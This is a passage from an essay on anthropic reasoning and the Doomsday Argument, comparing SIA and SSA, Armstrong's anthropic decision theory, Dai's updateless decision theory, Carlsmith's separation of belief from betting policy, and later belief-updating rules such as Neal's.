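Total utilitarians can also look pessimistic about survival. Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010) that SIA has its own doomsday argument, based on the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents nearly all dead matter from giving rise to lasting, expanding life. Few civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes early, whereas many reach it and then die out if the filter comes late. SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers like us, and therefore to a filter that is still ahead.

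Grace asked in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* why SIA avoids the original conclusion but not this one. Learning a birth rank cancels the extra weight SIA gives to the larger world, but learning that our civilisation is at its present stage does not, because a late filter leaves more civilisations at that stage.

Armstrong translated this argument into ADT in 2015. Suppose that early and late filters are equally likely, that a late one would destroy a civilisation with 90% probability, and that survival is worth 100 units. Each civilisation can pay for complete protection. A civilisation that cares only about itself should pay up to 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 units. Now suppose there is one civilisation at our stage if the filter is early and 1,000 if it is late, and that their decisions are linked. A total utilitarian then weighs one wasted payment if the filter is early against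 1,000 useful ones if it is late, and should pay up to 90 × 1,000/1,001, or about 89.9 units. The total utilitarian acts as if a late filter were 99.9% likely, though it still assigns that a probability of 50%.

The underlying argument is disputed. Armstrong at first saw no flaw in it, but retracted that view in *SIA won't doom you*, partly because we know the approximate age of the galaxy and arguments about the filter depend on time. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that if advanced civilisations run simulations containing many observers like us, SIA also favours worlds in which civilisations last long enough to run them.

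### Is there any added risk?

*The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* concludes that "there is no actual increased risk". This is true by construction in ADT, because the theory never updates the prior on birth rank. The claim is more informative as a prediction about behaviour. If the average utilitarian only looks pessimistic, there should be bets on which the pessimism disappears.

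Some bets distinguish an average utilitarian from someone who believes that doom is likely. Suppose coupons X and Y each pay £1 to every human who ever lives, instead of to one person. The average gain is then £1 whenever a coupon pays, so both are worth 90p and the average utilitarian is indifferent. Someone who believed the chance of survival was 0.9% would still value Y about 101 times as highly as X. An average utilitarian who also adopted that belief would count the population twice, and their odds on one person's bet would fall from 9:1,000 to 9:1,000,000.

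Average and total utilitarians also differ on decisions about preventing extinction. A reader asked Armstrong whether we must still behave as if the risk were higher, for example by investing in defences or by partying. He answered yes for a consistent average utilitarian and no for a total utilitarian, and said that selfish agents were trickier. His answer for the average utilitarian fits partying now, but it seems too hasty for defences. If everyone who ever lives has the same welfare, survival does not change the average, so an average utilitarian has no reason to invest in defences.

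If doom would be painful, the same agent has a strong reason to prevent it, because the suffering would fall on a small population. Armstrong imagined a reactor that could supply free energy to all future generations at a small risk of catastrophe. A total utilitarian would switch it on, but an average utilitarian would give up a great deal to avoid the risk, since the benefits would be spread over a vast population. No single revealed probability of doom predicts all these choices.

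### Whom the average counts

Few people would accept average utilitarianism once they saw what else it recommends. In Bostrom's UN++ thought experiment, a world government fears gamma-ray bursts that would hurt people without killing them, so it resolves to create a great many more humans if the bursts occur. Under SSA, this resolution makes the bursts less probable. *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* shows that an average utilitarian would approve of the plan even though it has no effect on the bursts, because the extra people would lower the average suffering without easing the pain of anyone the bursts hurt.

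The average also depends on whom the agent counts. If it leaves out our three-armed descendants, both worlds contain 200 billion people who count, and its odds at rank 100 billion return from 9:1,000 to 9:1. Counting the descendants along with a quintillion aliens who exist in either case also brings the odds to almost exactly 9:1, because humanity's fate then barely changes the size of the population. Armstrong noticed this in 2011 and pointed out that an agent who averages only over its own copies avoids the problem with outsiders such as these aliens.

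Armstrong accepts both criticisms and uses them to support his account. The Doomsday Argument's answer depends on the reference class, so a faithful translation into decisions should vary with it too. If the bets look absurd, he blames the "quirky nature of average utilitarianism". This is a good reply to anyone who takes such bets as evidence that extinction is near. It is a weaker explanation of why people find the Doomsday Argument persuasive, since Leslie was making a claim about when humanity will end, not choosing between coupons as an average utilitarian.

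## Whether the question of what to believe remains

An updateless agent can decide how to bet on doomsday in every case without revising its 10% prior for doom soon. That doesn't obviously help someone who only wants to know how long humanity is likely to last. Jacques Mallah, a physicist, raised this objection the day after Dai proposed the approach on their mailing list in 2001. Mallah wrote that decision theory is about maximising a utility function, whereas people turn to anthropic reasoning when they "want to find out some information".

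Dai replied that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing else constrains how people reason: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions."

Accuracy also seems to constrain what to believe, since we can score beliefs without any bets. *Dynamic rationality* describes a rule for updating beliefs about one's own place in the world, which Schwarz and Chris Meacham both arrived at. Under idealised conditions, only this rule maximises expected accuracy, and only agents who follow it are safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Schwarz doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone.

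A score also has to combine the errors of different people. Suppose the person with rank 100 billion states a probability x for doom soon, and the penalty is the square of the error. Under the prior, the expected penalty is 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9x², which is lowest when x is 10%. If we first divide each penalty by the number of people who ever live, the best x is 99.1%. It seems odd that one person's mistake should matter less because more people are born later, but a believer in SSA could reply that dividing gives the expected penalty for a person drawn at random, and that we should think of ourselves as such a person. Choosing how to combine the errors therefore raises the same dispute between the two rules.

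### Frequencies and sure losses

Another critic, in a LessWrong discussion with Dai, complained that UDT mostly avoids the problem. If someone copies you repeatedly, you will see some results more often than others, and the critic thought a theory of anthropics should predict how often.

Dai answered with a thought experiment in which a remembered frequency is a bad guide. In each round, an experimenter takes a person, A, and makes two copies, B and C. All three guess whether they are A and then learn the answer. For each correct guess, a fresh copy of the guesser eats a cake. The experimenter then deletes everyone except A, who starts the next round. The person left at the end remembers being A every time, yet always guessing "not A" earns two cakes a round, while always guessing "A" earns one. The critic called it cheating to delete observers, and pointed out that only a third of those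 who learn their label are A. That frequency does support guessing "not A", but only because it counts the people who were deleted.

Armstrong raises the same difficulty in *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*. If an event has a probability of 10%, I expect to see events like it about a tenth of the time. But when there are several copies of me, "I" could mean one of them, all of them or some weighted average.

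In *Solving the Doomsday argument*, Armstrong describes two frequencies for birth ranks. Both assume that history runs a vast number of times and that doom comes soon in a tenth of the runs. The first is the proportion of people with rank 100 billion who live in runs where doom comes soon. Every run contains one such person, so the proportion is a tenth. For the second, a time traveller picks one person at random from each run, and we keep only the runs where that person has rank 100 billion. Doom comes soon in 99.1% of those. Armstrong thinks the usual Doomsday Argument is about the first frequency, so the prior is unchanged. However, both frequencies are real, and we could not learn which one should guide our beliefs by repeating history.

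Bets don't settle the matter either. Philosophers often try to show that someone's probabilities are faulty with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person would accept one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard*, another of Armstrong's posts, points out that this argument fails if the person doesn't exist in one of the possible outcomes, because nobody is there to win or lose. We could repair the argument by supposing that the person cares about something besides themselves, but then the result depends on their values again.

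Even when the person always exists, a sure loss doesn't show which of their commitments is at fault. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post, discusses a Dutch book that Briggs devised for Sleeping Beauty. In one version, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins her $17 on heads and loses her $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins her $6 on tails and loses her $19 on heads. If heads and tails are equally likely, the Sunday bet is worth taking.

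When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she follows evidential decision theory and cares about her other awakening, she counts the second bet twice after tails. Its expected value is then 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she takes that bet too. After heads she wins $17 on the first bet and loses $19 on the second, and after tails she loses $14 and wins $12, so she loses $2 overall either way.

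The post defends Beauty's credence. If she could commit on Sunday, she would agree to take only the first bet. And if she avoided the loss by changing her probability for tails, she would have to change it again whenever she changed her mind about decision theory or about how much she cared for her other awakening. This is a good objection to Dai's reply to Mallah, because neither change would give her any evidence about the coin.

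### Carlsmith's separation of belief and policy

Carlsmith (2022) agrees with Mallah in the doctoral thesis *A Stranger Priority?*. Suppose you know that someone tossed a coin to decide whether to poison your sandwich. You may refuse a bet that pays $100 if the sandwich is poisoned and costs $100 if it isn't, because you won't have much use for money if you are about to die. Your refusal doesn't show that you think poison is less than 50% likely.

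He makes the same point about Sleeping Beauty. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 may reject an even bet on heads because they would lose it twice after tails, but they can still leave the room expecting to find heads as often as after any other fair toss. When Carlsmith wonders whether the universe contains many copies of him, he is asking what kind of world he lives in, and he often can't decide how to bet until he has some idea of the answer. In a footnote, he calls Armstrong's theory interesting but says it seems to leave the epistemic questions unanswered.

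Carlsmith doesn't reject updateless theories. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds you stranded in a desert and will save you only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 once you reach the city. You should want to be someone who pays. But you don't need to convince yourself in the city that refusing would put you back in the desert. You can know that you would get away with refusing and pay anyway. Carlsmith would treat anthropic bets the same way. If your later choices conflict with the policy you would have wanted, he would have you change your decision theory and leave your credences alone.

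Carl Shulman asked what is left of Carlsmith's credences if he defends SIA but acts on a policy that cancels its effects. Shulman suggested that Carlsmith would then be like a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, allowed that the criticism might ultimately apply, but replied that people with other values and decision theories will still ask whether to believe the Doomsday Argument.

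Carlsmith thinks SIA is better than SSA, partly because the probabilities SSA gives can depend on people you already know you are not. Suppose God creates one person in a red jacket and nine in blue, all in the dark, and tosses a coin. After heads, God kills the people in blue, and after tails, the person in red. You survive. SSA and SIA both put the probability of heads at 10%, since that is the chance that your jacket is red. But if God creates only the person in red after heads and only the nine in blue after tails, SSA gives heads 50%, while SIA still gives 10%. Carlsmith doesn't think it should matter whether the others died or never existed.

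SIA would leave the reader's credence in doom soon at 10%. Carlsmith is cautious about applying it, though, because he thinks the best version of SIA implies certainty that the universe is infinite and then gives no way to tell which infinite universe we are in.

### Can behaviour reveal a credence?

Suppose one person believes SSA and values total welfare, while another is an updateless average utilitarian. At rank 100 billion, both will bet on survival at odds of 9:1,000. To tell them apart, we need a choice whose value doesn't depend on how likely doom is.

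The choice of whether to create extra people can show whether someone is a total or an average utilitarian, whatever they believe about extinction. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 10, and one person of each kind could create a million extra people with a welfare of 6, whether or not doom comes soon. The total utilitarian creates them because this adds 6 million units of welfare in both worlds. The average utilitarian refuses because it lowers average welfare in both. Once we know their values, we can infer from their bets that the total utilitarian is 99.1% sure of doom soon and the average utilitarian only 10%.

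The test fails for an updateless agent with more unusual values, such as one who adds up welfare but counts each person in the surviving world a thousandth as much as each person in the doomed one.

| | Odds on survival at rank 100 billion | Creates the extra people? |
|---|---|---|
| SSA believer who values the total | 9:1,000 | Yes |
| Updateless average utilitarian | 9:1,000 | No |
| Updateless agent who discounts the surviving world | 9:1,000 | Yes |

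The discounting agent and the SSA believer agree on every choice of this kind. Expected utility multiplies each world's probability by the value of what happens there, so dividing either by 1,000 has the same effect. The average utilitarian differs because they divide by the population itself, which grows when they add people.

So behaviour can separate credences from values only if we limit what an agent may value. Dai set no such limit in 2001, when he told Mallah that one can care about any property of the whole structure of computation. Most of us would find it hard to believe that someone cared a thousand times less about people merely because humanity had survived, and would more naturally conclude that they thought survival was unlikely. An agent who thought survival unlikely would also be more surprised to see it than one who only cared less about people if it happened, though no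 bet would reveal this.

### Dai's doubts about the preferences

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* includes two doubts that bear on the Doomsday Argument. UDT treats different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences, which Dai thought "seems to sidestep the problem". Dai also asked where these preferences are supposed to come from, even if this treatment is right. Someone unsure whether to bet at 9:1 or at 9:1,000 can't decide by consulting their preferences if they are unsure what those preferences are.

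The other doubt concerns indexical values, which are values about oneself, such as wanting *me* to be happy rather than someone exactly like me. Dai's formula assigns a value to a complete history of the world, and that history doesn't specify which inhabitant is you. UDT therefore assumes that the agent has no indexical values, but people seem to have them. These values are also unstable. Before you are copied, you may want both copies to do well, but afterwards each copy wants the best for itself.

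One commenter replied that committing in advance to care about your copies is always sensible, so not doing so is a failure of rationality, like planning to save money and then spending it. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. The reply also doesn't apply to the selfish reader of the doomsday example, who has no copies and never had a chance to commit.

A similar exchange took place in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. One person argued that an agent with indexical values should modify itself to become updateless and drop those values. The reply was that the agent should then be updateless relative to its beliefs at that moment, which may already include an anthropic update. Someone who learned their birth rank years ago and becomes updateless today would start from 99.1% if they had followed SSA and from 10% if they had followed SIA, so they would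 have to decide what to believe before they could stop updating.

### Armstrong on people without duplicates

Armstrong (2021) has since defended a definite answer to that question in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, which considers cases in which nobody has an exact duplicate. SIA multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability that you would exist if the theory were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. An outside observer who learned that you exist would do the same. If the doomed and surviving histories are alike up to the present, a particular person with rank 100 billion is equally likely to exist in both, so the probability that doom comes soon stays at 10%.

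*Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* supports this with a story about two roads through a wood, one of which may be booby-trapped. If you come out alive, any trap must have been on the other road, and you would conclude the same about a roadblock. Suppose the trap kills slowly enough for its victim to see death coming. At that moment, you and the person you would have been on the other road are both alive with ordinary evidence, so the coming death seems to be no reason for the two of you to update differently. Armstrong extends this reasoning to people who lived through the Cuban missile crisis and to an imaginary machine that watched life begin.

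The story is about dangers we have already survived, but the Doomsday Argument is about people not yet born. Armstrong's post addresses that argument by comparing history to rowing across a lake that may be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres wide. A rower who has gone 50 metres has learned nothing about the lake's width, since they would have got that far on any of the three. But a parachutist who landed at a random point on the crossing, and found the starting shore 50 metres behind, should favour the 200-metre lake over the 100-kilometre one by a factor of 500. Defenders of SSA think our place in history is more like the parachutist's.

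Armstrong concedes that anyone who wants SSA's answer can get it by dividing each world's prior by the number of observers in it. He calls this "use weird priors, get weird results". In the running example, this division raises the probability of doom soon to 99.1% before any update on birth rank, and the ordinary update then does not change it.

These later posts complement ADT, although they also limit its claim to replace anthropic probabilities. In the discussion of his 2017 post, Armstrong did reject "the very notion that anthropic probabilities make sense", but he was talking about questions such as which of two almost identical agents you are. His answer was that you are both and control what both do. If you have no duplicate, that question doesn't arise, and you can have both a probability of extinction and a theory of what to do about it. For people with duplicates, Armstrong still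 held that no theory of anthropic probability gives sensible numbers, not even SIA.

We may have duplicates, since an infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of us. Armstrong therefore confines his argument to regions such as the observable universe. A reader of *Solving the Doomsday argument* objected that this leaves ordinary science unexplained. We believe that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 3 kelvin because that is what we measure. But if the universe were infinite and the true figure were 30 kelvin, infinitely many civilisations would still measure 3 by chance.

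Counting the people who share our evidence can't rule this out, because there are infinitely many of them in either case. We can rule it out by comparing the share of observers who measure 3 kelvin, but the same method favours universes where civilisations die out early, since people at our early stage are a larger share of the observers there. The reader had found no approach that explained the science without also predicting doom. Armstrong suggested some ways of limiting which observers count, and admitted that the infinite case was unsolved.

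Armstrong submitted the ADT paper, which sets out his decision-based approach, to seven philosophy journals, including *Mind*, *Synthese* and the *Journal of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright, and others rejected it after asking for revisions. By his account, reviewers thought the paper unimportant or were committed to treating anthropics as a matter of probability. He said he might have explained it badly, but the reviewers didn't agree on what was wrong with the explanation. He also said that, to people who work on anthropic probability, the paper answers the wrong question while claiming that theirs is meaningless.

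### Rules for belief since ADT

Researchers continue to propose rules for what to believe. Radford Neal's 2006 rule, full non-indexical conditioning, uses everything you know, down to your most trivial memories, but treats it only as evidence that someone with those memories exists. Your memories include your birth rank k, so only the kth human could have them. Let ε be the tiny probability that the kth human, if there is one, has exactly your memories. The probability of your evidence is then ε if the total number of humans N is at least k, and zero otherwise. The rule excludes only totals below your rank, so the probability of doom soon stays at 10%.

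Brewer and colleagues add SSA's sampling step, which multiplies the probability by 1/N and brings back the 99.1%, because they think Neal's rule lets us infer too much from the mere fact that we exist. In their example, someone has no idea how often life arises on suitable planets and spreads their prior evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's rule, that person becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. With the sampling step, the person concludes only that observers were likely to appear somewhere.

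The sampling step has odd results of its own. If a calamity left only one person alive, and that person knew they were the last, the factor of 1/N would count against a large past population. Brewer and colleagues accept this, but reply that any statistical method misleads people who get unusual data, and that the last survivor would have plenty of other evidence about the past.

If the reference class contains only you, the factor of 1/N disappears and their rule becomes Neal's. Their claim that any large enough class will work is therefore less reassuring for the Doomsday Argument, where a class of one gives 10% and a class of all humans gives 99.1%.

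Other work starts from the policy that is best when chosen in advance and looks for credences that would justify it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a causal decision theorist can reach that policy by believing that they might be a simulation inside someone else's prediction. Earlier results, such as Taylor's, covered exact copies, while Cooper and colleagues also allow other people's choices to depend on yours in more complicated ways.

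In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other, and Theodora decides twice without remembering the first time. Each time, Theodora acts as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually copied the majority. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. With this credence, causal decision theory permits her to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best policy and is worth about 2.19 on the example's scale. But it also permits her never to cooperate, which is worth about 2.08, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy and is worth about 1.68.

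Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable credences always permit the best policy if the other people's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. If their behaviour can jump suddenly, no reasonable credences will always work. Theodora doesn't need to simulate anyone, so the 6/7 may just be a number that makes the decision come out right, rather than evidence about where Dorothea is.

More than one credence can also support the same policy. Causal decision theory with SIA and evidential decision theory with SSA, if the reference class is limited to observers who share your evidence, can both give the best advance decisions. But before people learn their birth ranks, the probability of doom soon is about 0.01% under the first combination and 10% under the second. *Anthropics*, an overview of the field, adds that SSA with a wider reference class can't give the best decisions under any standard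 decision theory.
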